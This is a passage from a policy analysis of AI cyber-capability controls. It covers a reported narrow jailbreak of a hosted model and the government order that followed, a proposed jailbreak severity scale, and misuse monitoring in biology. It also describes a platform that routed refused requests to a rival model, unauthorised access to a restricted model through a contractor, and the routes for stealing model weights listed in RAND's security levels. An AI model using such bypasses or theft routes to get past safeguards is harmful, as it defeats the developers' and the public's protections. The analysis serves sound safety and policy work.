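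When the new classifier blocks a request, Fable 5 passes it to Opus 4.8, one of the models that can produce the same output. For these vulnerabilities, the block may only change which Claude model answers. In the displacement formula from the first section, this is the case where d and q are both about 1, so the number of assisted attempts is about N whatever share the hosted model blocks. The new classifier reduces risk only if the technique, used on other software, could have got more out of Fable 5 than anyone can get out of Opus 4.8.

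### Whether one narrow bypass is a failure

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), issued on the evening of the shutdown, argues that the jailbreak did not justify withdrawing the model. It describes the jailbreak as narrow, meaning that it unlocks a specific behaviour and little else. It argues that every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to jailbreaks of this kind, and that recalling models over them would "essentially halt all new model deployments" at every frontier developer. Anthropic had aimed to make narrow jailbreaks of little use to attackers, make universal ones very resource-intensive to develop, and catch successful attacks quickly through monitoring, rather than to block every jailbreak. Before the release, Anthropic, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and private firms had tested the safeguards for thousands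 of hours without finding a universal jailbreak.

The government's treatment of other models supports this argument. The AI Security Institute's universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5, reported in May, was at least in principle a more serious kind of failure than the one in Amazon's report, yet it led to no known export-control order. It is hard to defend a rule under which Fable 5 is withdrawn for a narrow bypass while GPT-5.5 stays on sale after a universal one, though GPT-5.5 may have been less capable.

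Security specialists outside Anthropic mostly took its side. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) quotes Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, who had spoken to technical staff involved and thought the findings were not unique to Anthropic's models. People familiar with Amazon's concerns told Axios that these centred on demonstration code of a kind security teams often use to understand and fix flaws. Moussouris read the research and reached a similar view, according to the trade publication CyberScoop. In her own post, she called on the government to lift the controls, arguing that defence improves when defenders find bugs first. More than 80 security executives and experts signed an open letter asking for the same. The letter, quoted in Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026), argued that the order had taken the best models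 away from defenders "without any real risk to justify it".

These reviewers were not entirely independent. Anthropic gave Moussouris her copy of the research, and people who defend systems for a living have an interest in access to the best tools. Their agreement is still some evidence, because they know better than most what an attacker could do with the outputs.

David Sacks has explained the government's position more clearly than the Commerce Department has. Sacks, formerly the administration's lead adviser on AI, co-chairs the president's council of science advisers. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* reports his account, in which a trusted partner broke through the guardrails that separate the consumer model from the unrestricted cyber abilities of Mythos. Sacks said the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei,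 to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and reluctantly imposed the controls when he refused. He argued that a bypass that lets people operate a cyberweapon is serious. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, a senior official told Politico that the controls were "a last resort" after hours of begging.

The case for withdrawal is stronger than Anthropic's statement acknowledged. "Fix it or withdraw it" is a weaker demand than "have no jailbreaks", and a developer could meet it without solving the problem of robustness. Anthropic's warning about a halt to all deployments applies to the stricter demand. Amazon's results also set no upper limit on what the technique could do. Weaker models could reproduce a handful of the outputs, but the same bypass, used on other software, might have yielded outputs they could not match. On Friday evening nobody outside Anthropic had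 much basis for judging that. Because Fable 5 was a hosted model, a pause could also be reversed, whereas help given to an attacker could not.

Anthropic's own categories also partly support the government's position. The company classes exploit development as high-risk dual use and says it blocks the automatic generation of exploits. In its 12 June statement, it mentioned only the identification of minor, previously known vulnerabilities. On 30 June it added the demonstration code, but still classed the episode as a borderline case involving routine defensive work. Anthropic thus judged the breach by how much the output helped an attacker, although its rule on exploits makes no exception for code that offers little help. Its description may still be fair for code that Haiku 4.5 can write.

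Other parts of the government's case are weaker. The news site We Got This Covered reported an unnamed official's claim that the National Security Agency had verified Amazon's findings, but did not include the evidence. The news outlet Semafor reported that officials also suspected a China-linked group of gaining access to Mythos, but Anthropic said that nobody raised this in the talks about Fable 5. The order also matched the danger poorly because it barred foreign nationals. If Anthropic had been able to check nationality, American criminals could have kept using the same jailbreak.

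On the evidence published since, Anthropic probably had the better argument about this bypass, which was that a classifier had failed but the risk of a serious attack had hardly changed. Fortune (2026) reports that officials heard this argument before the order and did not accept it. Their position makes more sense as a rule for the first few days after a discovery, when the extent of a bypass is still unknown. Such a rule needs a deadline and a test for restoring access, but Lutnick's letter applied "until further notice" and included no such test.

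The government did not ultimately insist on zero jailbreaks either. It let Fable 5 return with a fix for one technique, while Anthropic was saying openly that people would find more jailbreaks and that full robustness is probably impossible. Researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, examined the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If so, the department's own experts thought well of the safeguards that had prompted the order.

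The company also promised to give government testers earlier access to future models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, let them test the safeguards as well, and tell officials quickly about significant jailbreaks. OpenAI and other rivals are not obliged to match these terms, though another developer did begin a launch in June with a small group of partners at the government's request.

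### Grading jailbreaks by severity

Part of the trouble in June was that the two sides had no shared measure of how serious a jailbreak was. Anthropic has since proposed one, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The scale has five levels: CJS-0 (none, or "informational"), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

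An assessor scores the jailbreak on four axes:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have. The top score of 4 means output at the level of a human expert, or a significant speed-up for experts, with severe consequences if misused.
- Breadth is how many different targets or kinds of attack the same technique works on. A technique that works on a single vulnerability scores 0.
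- Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill with language models it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique. A public jailbreak gets full marks, while one that took months of specialist work, or that a trusted reporter has kept confidential, scores 0.

The sum of the scores gives a provisional level. Assessors may raise it, for example if the jailbreak has revealed a critical new flaw in widely used software or if no quick fix exists, but they may not lower it. If capability gain scores zero, scoring stops and the finding is CJS-0, however broad, easy and well known the technique is.

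Anthropic illustrates this rule with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. If someone had jailbroken a model that month and used it to find the flaw when no other tool could, the jailbreak would have been serious. The same jailbreak today would be rated CJS-0, because the flaw is famous and every scanner detects it.

This is a sensible measure of marginal risk. It would also have given the two sides in June a specific question to settle, namely whether Fable 5 had provided Amazon's researchers with anything that existing tools could not. If Anthropic's tests are right, it had not, and the finding was CJS-0. Anthropic drafted the scale after the dispute, so it is no surprise that the scale supports Anthropic's side, but Amazon's involvement makes the proposal harder to dismiss as self-serving.

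Because the baseline moves, a jailbreak's severity rating can fall even when the danger to the public rises. Log4Shell became less dangerous because people learned of it and patched their systems, but a capability can also lose its rating because a rival has published a model that offers it to everyone. Raman and colleagues warn about this slippery slope. A regulator that uses the scale would need to track the baseline as well as the rating. Otherwise it could report increasingly mild jailbreaks in a year when attacks became easier.

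The scale also lacks a target. For the most severe jailbreaks, Anthropic promises to start work on preliminary mitigations as soon as it confirms their severity, and it is setting up round-the-clock monitoring of the channels for reporting them. But it has not tied any level to withdrawing a model, so the question that divided the two sides in June would still be open for a CJS-2 or CJS-3 jailbreak. A developer could turn the scale into a prevention target quite easily, for instance by promising to close every CJS-3 jailbreak within a day. Anthropic still presents the scale as an early draft and invites criticism.

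### What monitoring found in biology

A business partner found Fable 5's jailbreak by looking for it. Outsiders don't see most misuse of a hosted model, so the developer has to find it in its own traffic. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) described five cases in which researchers had used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development. The company believes no private firm had published such evidence before. It withheld the names of people, institutions and countries, and it does not claim that any of the researchers intended harm. None of the five cases involved Fable 5 or a Mythos model.

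The first case began in May 2026, when a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research, to be carried out by a military institute, would have made a mosquito-borne virus more harmful. Investigators traced the request to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to Claude from countries where Anthropic does not offer it. The platform's developers had built in a fallback to a competitor's model for requests Claude would refuse. Anthropic banned the accounts, worked with partners to take down the networks behind them, and informed governments and the other affected AI companies, but the operator was back within days.

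In the second case, a researcher planned experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals, exchanging thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. The classifiers on stronger models limited this work to Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's weakest class of model, and Anthropic estimates that their help was mainly clerical. The classifiers did not stop the other three projects. In one, Claude Opus 5 took roughly an hour to draft an entire grant application about the virus family that includes smallpox. The classifiers allowed it because the stated aim was to weaken a virus. The other two projects concerned venoms and toxins with both medical and harmful uses, and went ahead largely unhindered "by design". Anthropic had built its biology classifier mainly to keep novices from making known weapons, and these were professionals working on new compounds.

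CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* opens by reporting that Anthropic "blocked" the scientists. Anthropic did ban their accounts after investigating, but in three of the five cases the scientists had already received substantial help. The article also applies a caveat that Anthropic wrote about laboratory evaluations to the five cases. Such evaluations can show that a model has a capability, but not that anyone would use it for weapons.

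These three cases would not count as failures under a near-zero target, because the classifier seems to have worked in the domains it was built to cover. A developer could therefore meet a very strict failure limit on known weapons while its model helped with research that its own investigators found worrying. Widening the limit to cover such research would block a great deal of legitimate medical work, since a vaccine laboratory can make the same request. Anthropic concludes that the only safe way to offer advanced biological capabilities is to vetted users, with filters kept for the most dangerous material.

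The cases also give some evidence of displacement, which is rarely observed. The platform in the first case automatically moved blocked requests to another company's model, so d was close to 1 for its customers. How much they lost by the switch is unknown. The bird flu researcher ended up with weaker help, which is a gain from the classifiers even though the research continued.

Detecting this kind of activity depends on hosting the model. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* points out that Anthropic could find the activity partly because Claude runs on a system the company oversees. Anthropic's view was still incomplete, because some of the platform's traffic went through services that retain no data, and users continued to reach Claude that way after the bans. In a separate sweep of 30 days of activity linked to adversarial state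 institutions, Anthropic found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. That figure is a minimum, so a count of 70 next year could reflect more misuse or better monitoring.

Comparing two independent detection methods gives a rough estimate of what monitoring misses. Suppose, for illustration, that classifier alerts find 20 worrying projects and a separate review of suspicious accounts finds 15, with ten on both lists. The alerts caught two-thirds of the projects that the review found. If they also caught two-thirds of all worrying projects, there were 30 in total. The two methods together found 25, so five escaped both. The estimate will be too low if the same precautions hide people from both methods, which is likely when a platform exists to provide those precautions. Even so, a developer that published such a comparison would give outsiders some idea of its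 residual risk, which a list of disrupted cases cannot do.

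## Access for vetted defenders only: Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026, two months before it released Fable 5, Anthropic announced a similar model, Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that was unusually good at breaking into software. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, Anthropic offered it only to organisations that would use it for defence. The programme aimed to get software repaired before attackers had anything comparable.

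### Who received the model, and on what terms

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) explains why the company limited access to Mythos Preview to vetted defenders. Like its successor Mythos 5, the model was better at hacking than nearly all human experts, and Anthropic did not yet have safeguards that would block its most dangerous outputs. Mythos Preview had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let anyone crash a machine by connecting to it. It had also found a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated testing tools had run five million times without detecting the flaw. Anthropic expected such abilities to spread before long and wanted defenders to start early.

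Anthropic gave access to eleven launch partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They used the model as a hosted service, so Anthropic could cut off any of them. It promised up to $100 million in usage credits. After that, participants would pay $25 per million tokens (short pieces of text) sent and $125 per million received. Anthropic also gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

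In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). Each had to meet security requirements before joining. For most partners, Anthropic estimated that a major attack on their code could affect more than 100 million people. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, also got access.

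Anthropic's policy in effect allowed almost no public access, hoping for a useful delay before anyone else offered the same capabilities. In April it did not say how long that delay might last. In June it estimated that many other companies would have models of this class within six to twelve months. Its own public release came much sooner. In a post on 2 June, it wrote that it had not yet built safeguards robust enough for general access and that, to its knowledge, no other developer had either. A week later it put Fable 5 on sale. Either the safeguards were almost finished when it wrote the post, or its standard was looser than the post implied.

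### What the partners found and fixed

By 22 May, Anthropic and its first partners, about 50 in number, had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026). The internet company Cloudflare had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them of high or critical severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with an older Claude model.

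Outsiders cannot check the figure of 10,000, because partners keep the details private until they have fixed the flaws. In June, The Next Web's *Anthropic says Mythos is too dangerous for the public* objected that no one had independently verified Anthropic's claims. That is fair for the total, but outsiders have checked some of the flaws found in Anthropic's own scans of open-source software. By May, the model had rated 6,202 flaws in that software as high or critical. Reviewers, nearly all from six outside security firms, had assessed 1,752 of them. They judged 1,587 to be real (90.6%) and 1,094 to be as serious as the model had rated them (62.4%). If the rest are similar, about 3,900 of the 6,202 are both real and serious. Anthropic engages these firms, so they are not fully independent, but they do reproduce each bug.

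Anthropic (2026) keeps a public tally of the open-source findings. The tally covers all severity levels and all Claude models, so readers can learn little from it about Mythos Preview alone.

| Stage, as of 2 November 2026 | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates that Claude models produced | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Judged real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 5,087 |
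| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Known to be patched | 629 |

The reported findings include 3,225 that Anthropic sent to maintainers without outside review. Of the 6,009 that reviewers had confirmed, only 1,862 had moved past confirmation. Some of the others duplicate known bugs, but many are waiting because Anthropic and its reviewers lack the capacity to report them. Anthropic publishes a hash, a kind of fingerprint of the details, for each finding it has reported or plans to report. Once it releases the details, anyone can check them against the hash.

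The most important number in the table is the last, which shows that maintainers had patched about 12% of the flaws Anthropic reported. In May, they had patched 75 of the 530 high and critical flaws reported, or 14%. The two shares cover different sets of bugs, so they don't show that patching slowed down, but the number of reported flaws with no known fix had grown to about 4,500. Anthropic probably undercounts patches, because maintainers sometimes fix a bug without saying so, but a patch protects only the users who install it.

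In May, Anthropic also put the average time to patch a serious bug at two weeks. That average must mainly reflect bugs that were fixed at all. Many open-source maintainers are volunteers, and some had asked Anthropic to slow down. Companies fixing their own code were much faster. In three weeks, customers patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities using Claude Opus 4.7, a model already on general sale. Exclusive access to a model that is better at finding bugs is therefore worth less than it seems where nobody has time to fix them.

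### How soon another developer reached the same result

The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* gives an outside measure of the capabilities Anthropic was withholding. The institute built The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network that runs from first exploring the network to taking it over. The institute estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete the attack. In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. The model completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model.

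In May the institute published *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, which reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished 3 of 10. Judging by when the results appeared, OpenAI had matched Anthropic's April score about a month later. GPT-5.5 was on general sale, and the institute had developed a universal jailbreak for it in six hours. So by May a capable attacker might have been able to buy access to a model close in capability to the one Anthropic was reserving for defenders.

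Ten attempts are too few to rank the models with confidence. With 3 successes out of 10, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. If two models were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one between 3 and 6 more than a third of the time. But the newer Mythos version also finished a second simulation, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before, so some of its lead is probably real.

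The simulated networks were easier targets than most real ones. The attacker started with network access and faced no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems by itself, but that the tests could not show how it would perform against well-defended ones. Many hospitals and schools presumably have small, weakly defended systems.

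### A contractor's access

According to a Bloomberg report relayed in *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), a handful of people in a private Discord group got past the restriction on the day Anthropic announced the model. One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group combined this person's access with information about Anthropic's past practices, which hackers had taken from the AI training company Mercor, and guessed where the model was located online. According to The Next Web, the group proved its access to Bloomberg with screenshots and a live demonstration. Anthropic said it was investigating the report and had no evidence that the access extended beyond the contractor's systems.

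Control of accounts and permissions at a supplier seems to have failed. The model's refusals played no part, and despite the word "leaked" in the headline, none of these reports claims that the group copied the weights. Anthropic could therefore still revoke the group's credentials, move the model or cut off the contractor, though it could not take back any answers the group had already received. Bloomberg reported that the group had avoided using the model for cyberattacks, which was lucky for Anthropic because the group still had access two weeks after the announcement. The contractor had passed Anthropic's vetting, and monitoring had not caught the misuse of its access.

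David Lindner, head of information security at the software company Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that this was "bound to happen", since thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access. He also said, without offering evidence, that China must already have the model. To illustrate his first point, if 200 organisations each gave 25 people access, and each person had an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of letting an outsider in during a year, the chance of at least one leak would be 1 − 0.999^5,000, or about 99%. To keep it below 5%, the chance per person would have to be about 1 in 100,000. Each added partner makes a near-zero limit on leaks harder to meet, but the benefit to defence depends on having many partners.

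### Tiers of trust

Anthropic has since moved from inviting participants to taking applications. Its *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes the three tiers that the company introduced on 6 October. Existing Glasswing members move to the highest tier.

| Tier | Examples of permitted work | Who can apply | Approved users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Analysing malware, responding to incidents, confirming vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals | No default limit |
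| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing, writing exploits | Organisations | Up to 75 |
| Specialized Access | Authorised test attacks on power grids, flight systems and similar targets | Organisations, after a review with the US government | Up to 25 |

Every tier includes Mythos models. Applicants prove their identity, and Anthropic usually keeps their data to look for misuse. For the two upper tiers, an organisation must also attest that it runs background checks and controls the devices its staff use. Extortion, denial-of-service attacks and physical damage remain forbidden to everyone, and Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at any time. The user limits address Lindner's worry. With the same invented risk of 1 in 1,000 per person, a team of 75 has about a 7% chance of a leak in a year. The lowest tier has no user limit and aims for a decision within two days, so it relies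 more on the remaining filters.

Another approach is to give defenders the model's results but not the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes a service, available to business customers since August, in which Mythos 5 scans their code and returns a list of flaws with suggested patches. Customers cannot ask the model to write an exploit. This removes most of the opportunity for jailbreaks, but a list of unpatched flaws is also useful to an attacker. The arrangement is safe only if customers scan code they own, which is hard to ensure with open-source code that anyone can copy.

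OpenAI has made similar choices. In June, Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that OpenAI was already vetting security researchers and organisations for access to models that could speed up their defensive work. In September, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the first model it rated "Critical" for cyber risk under its safety framework. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and Axios reported that month that OpenAI would limit the full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers. Unlike Anthropic in April, OpenAI sold a guarded version to the public and restricted access to the full capabilities. This is closer to how Anthropic handled Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

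### Preventing the spread or preparing for it

Glasswing rests on the assumption that the capability will spread anyway. *Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 paper by AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and entrepreneur Alexandr Wang, argues for keeping catastrophic capabilities from rogue actors such as terrorists. Toner summarises its three measures as tracking advanced chips, locking down model weights and building safeguards into models.

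The case for this is serious, and Toner accepts most of it. The argument is that AI may soon make attacks on infrastructure or with new pathogens much easier, that enough people would try them, that current defences could not reliably stop them, and that a single success might kill thousands or millions. If so, letting the capability spread after a delay would allow a catastrophe unless the defences were ready in time. The argument is strongest where defences take longest to build. Developers can patch software in weeks, but a vaccine against an unfamiliar pathogen takes longer to develop, make and distribute.

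Toner objects that the cost of reproducing any given level of AI ability falls quickly, even though reaching the frontier gets more expensive each year. She compares this to a world in which a nuclear weapon needs less and less uranium, until inspectors have to monitor anyone with a large enough plot of land. To limit who can build the most advanced systems, a government only has to watch a few huge computing clusters, but to deny everyone a fixed ability, such as helping a novice hack the power grid, it must watch more and more people and will still eventually fail.

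She still supports short delays, including the current practice of keeping frontier models private for months or years, because they lengthen the buffer. Better forecasts also lengthen it, because defenders can start work before a capability arrives. She also finds that many supporters of nonproliferation, when pressed, want to delay open releases by only a year or two. Much of the disagreement is then about whether a control has an end date, and Glasswing is compatible with either view.

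In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan focus on the drawbacks of controls that governments impose. They call an intervention extraordinary to the extent that it acts on expected rather than demonstrated harm, restricts people who are not responsible for the harm, and bypasses the normal lawmaking process. The order that took Fable 5 offline in June fits this description much better than Anthropic's decision to withhold its own model, which hardly counts as extraordinary because it was voluntary.

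Their main worry is that restrictions will escalate. If the aim is to stop a capability from spreading, and other developers catch up within months, the government will have to restrict open-weight models next, then ordinary API access and perhaps the movement of researchers. They point to the 1990s, when the US government restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released some. Court rulings and executive action eventually undid these restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking.

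Kapoor and Narayanan would rather invest in resilience, which they define as the capacity to withstand and adapt to harm. They note that automated bug-finding tools have outperformed people for years, and that defenders benefited even though anyone could download them. The comparison is helpful but incomplete, because five million runs of such tools missed the FFmpeg flaw, and Mythos Preview can both find a bug and write the exploit. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that the transition will be rough for schools, hospitals and small government agencies, and call Glasswing important but insufficient. They also admit that the US government is bad at the patient, many-sided work that resilience takes, which is one reason an order to a single company looks attractive.

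Bernardi and colleagues offer a way to see what that work would include. They trace a chain from the development of a capability through its diffusion and use to an initial harm and its wider impact. Withholding a model acts on diffusion. Their three kinds of adaptation, which they call avoidance, defence and remedy, act on the later links. For cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, they give these examples:

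- Avoidance: international agreements on prosecution and better detection of intruders.
- Defence: AI tools for defenders and networks for sharing information.
- Remedy: spare capacity, plans for rapid repair and compensation.

Nearly everything Glasswing has paid for is defence. If an attack shuts down a water company's computers, a patched browser is little help, and the staff need to be able to run the pumps by hand. Governments and utilities can prepare for that without access to any AI model, and the preparation stays useful when the next model appears.

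### How much repair a buffer allows

Toner admits that a buffer may be too short, or the necessary changes too hard, to prevent enormous damage. CyberScoop cites a joint report by three security organisations, the Cloud Security Alliance, the SANS Institute and OWASP, which found that in the near term defenders are "likely to be overwhelmed" by attackers who exploit flaws faster than anyone can patch them. Fortune (2026) drew a similar lesson from the Discord group's access to Mythos.

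A simple example with assumed repair rates illustrates how the length of a buffer affects exposure. If owners repair half of the remaining vulnerable systems every three months, the share still exposed after t months is 2^(−t/3). A four-month buffer therefore leaves about 40% exposed, and a seven-month buffer about 20%. The table adds two slower repair rates.

| Time to repair half of what remains | Exposed after 4 months | Exposed after 7 months |
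|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 40% | 20% |
| 6 months | 63% | 45% |
| 16 months | 84% | 74% |

The last row is a rough guess at the pace of open-source patching. Maintainers had patched 12% of Anthropic's reported findings by November. If the average report was then three months old, which is an assumption, maintainers fix half of the remaining findings every 16 months. At that pace, three extra months reduce exposure by only ten percentage points. Doubling the number of people who can write and install patches would achieve more. Half of the remaining findings would then be fixed every eight months, and about 55% would be exposed after seven months instead of 74%.

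The example also assumes that everyone gets fixes at the same rate, which is unlikely because Glasswing began with some of the richest technology companies in the world. Suppose instead that 80% of systems belong to owners who repair half of their remaining vulnerable systems every three months, and 20% belong to owners who repair nothing. The share of systems still vulnerable is then 52% after four months and 36% after seven, when more than half of the vulnerable systems belong to owners who repair nothing. A criminal who will attack anyone can move on to those systems, so the number of successful attacks may fall much less than the number of vulnerable systems.

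How much a buffer reduces harm therefore depends heavily on the slowest owners. In June, when about 200 organisations had access, Anthropic wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. Opening the lowest tier to individuals in October should bring in many more, but a school with no security staff has nobody to apply for access.

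## Restricted model weights: the LLaMA leak, security levels and the 2025 export rule

Anthropic let Glasswing's partners use Mythos Preview but kept the weights itself. A developer can also vet its users and then give them the weights. Meta did this in February 2023 with its language model LLaMA, and within about a week anyone could download the weights.

### How LLaMA got out

Meta approved applicants case by case, CyberScoop reported. The company wanted outside researchers to work on problems such as bias and false statements, which is easier with the model itself than through an API. Soon after the release, someone posted a torrent link on the message board 4chan. Everyone who downloads a file by torrent can also pass it on, so there is no central copy to delete. Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* called this the first public leak of a major technology company's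 proprietary AI model. Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had kept their newest models behind apps and APIs.

Meta could still turn away new applicants, ask websites to remove links and look for the leaker. According to Analytics India Magazine, the leaked files included an identifier unique to the person who had received them, but the torrent was still available days later. Tracing a leaker may deter the next one, but it doesn't remove the copies that strangers already have.

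In June 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg (US Senate, 2023). They asked how many researchers Meta had approved to use LLaMA, whether it had tracked the model's later use, and whether it had considered offering the model through an API or on its own systems. They also mentioned Alpaca, a chatbot that Stanford researchers had built from LLaMA and soon taken offline because it gave incorrect and troubling answers. Stanford could do this because it ran the service, but nobody could withdraw LLaMA once its weights had leaked.

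The senators thought Meta should have expected the leak, given how little it had done to protect the weights. A developer that hosts a model and vets its users has to judge whether each user is honest, but it can close an account if it judges wrongly, as Anthropic could after outsiders reached Mythos Preview through a contractor. A developer that shares weights must also trust each user's computer security, colleagues and future employers, and it cannot take the weights back if that trust is misplaced.

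The evidence of harm from LLaMA is thin. The senators cited people using it to automate conversations on the dating app Tinder. They also said it would write a begging message in the name of someone's son, which ChatGPT refused to do. They feared spam and fraud but conceded that the full scope of abuse was still unknown. The case therefore shows how easily restricted weights leak, but not how much damage a more capable model would do.

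### Security levels named for the attacker

An approved user, or someone close to one, probably leaked LLaMA's weights. Attackers without such access would have to break in. RAND (2024), a US research organisation, interviewed about 30 experts on how to protect weights and defined five security levels by the kind of attacker each should stop.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Main additions |
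|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs, and untargeted mass attacks | Standard commercial security products |
| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Best practice across the whole company; a few monitored locations for the weights |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates, terrorist groups, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Fewer people with access; software that hinders copying; two independent layers of defence |
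| 4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Critical protections built into hardware; four independent layers |
| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | An isolated network for weights not in production use; eight independent layers |

The levels are unusual prevention targets because they specify which attackers should fail but not how often anyone may succeed. RAND says that a system at levels 1 to 4 can "likely" stop the attackers specified for its level, and that a system at level 5 could plausibly be claimed to stop most of them. It does not promise a near-zero rate of theft at any level.

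RAND lists 38 ways to steal weights, in nine categories. These include running unauthorised code, compromising staff credentials, entering buildings, attacking suppliers, and bribing or coercing employees. Strong protection in one category does not make up for a gap in another, so a company with excellent software security can still lose its weights through careless contractors.

Some of the measures make the access of the developer's own staff more like that of hosted users. At level 3, even authorised employees can use the weights only through software that makes them hard to copy. At level 4, hardware also limits how fast data can leave the system, which slows copying because frontier models can run to terabytes. If a model takes up two terabytes and no more than ten gigabytes can leave each day, copying it takes 200 days. But the system also has to send answers to customers, so a popular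 service would need a much higher limit. RAND's experts disagreed sharply about whether such limits are useful.

Level 3 probably matters most for preventing misuse by individuals and small groups. A criminal or an angry employee might sell the weights or publish them, as happened with LLaMA, whereas a state that steals a model has good reason to keep it secret. In the displacement formula from the first section, a public leak raises q for every attacker, while a secret theft by a state adds one very capable attacker without changing q for the others.

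RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)*, published in August 2026, turns the description of level 3 into a list of 262 security controls, which RAND adapted from a catalogue by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. They address 31 attack vectors (routes to the weights) that RAND considers highly feasible. A company should be able to put the controls in place step by step within six to twelve months.

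That is fast for a security programme but slow compared with AI development. A company that started when the proposal came out would finish between February and August 2027. If Anthropic's June estimate is right, many other companies will have models like Mythos by about then, so the controls would mainly protect Mythos's successors. A near-zero target for theft achieves little if the developer starts working towards it only after finishing the dangerous model.

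In 2024, RAND judged that no company could reach level 5 yet, and that doing so would probably take help from national security agencies. In May 2026, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published a first version of a standard for it, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. They describe the attackers it is meant to stop as having state-level infrastructure and expertise years ahead of what is publicly known. Experts disagree on what it takes to stop such attackers. Some told RAND that the level 3 measures would be enough against anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state.

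Even perfect security for weights would not protect the know-how for building better models. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that this know-how is spread across code, documents and people's heads, and that a short conversation can be enough to pass some of it on. A rival that obtains it still has to train its own model, but may need less time or money.

### Where the leading developers stand

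Developers rarely say publicly which security level they have reached. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a commentary on the security of internal models, puts frontier companies at roughly level 3. On 4 December 2026, the Financial Times reported something similar about OpenAI and Anthropic, citing two people familiar with the matter. According to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*, the report placed both companies at level 3 or just below. Mehta's (2026) account of it, *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, puts both below level 3. Reuters could not verify the report.

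Newsit's *OpenAI και Anthropic*, a Greek account of the same report, says that Anthropic accepts it must invest more to counter advanced state attackers and sees this as a job for government as well as industry. OpenAI said that security is a core priority and that it uses several layers of protection, including its own AI. Neither company gave a level in these answers. If the Financial Times is right, both can resist ordinary criminals but probably not a determined intelligence agency. But this assessment is anonymous, and the difference between "at" and "just below" level 3 matters because protection against employees begins at level 3.

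As of early December 2026, no developer or government appears to have publicly confirmed that spies or criminals stole a frontier model's weights. RAND counts one known case, and arguably two, in which one of the best models of its time leaked irreversibly. The two are LLaMA and a model by the French company Mistral, whose chief executive confirmed a leak in January 2024.

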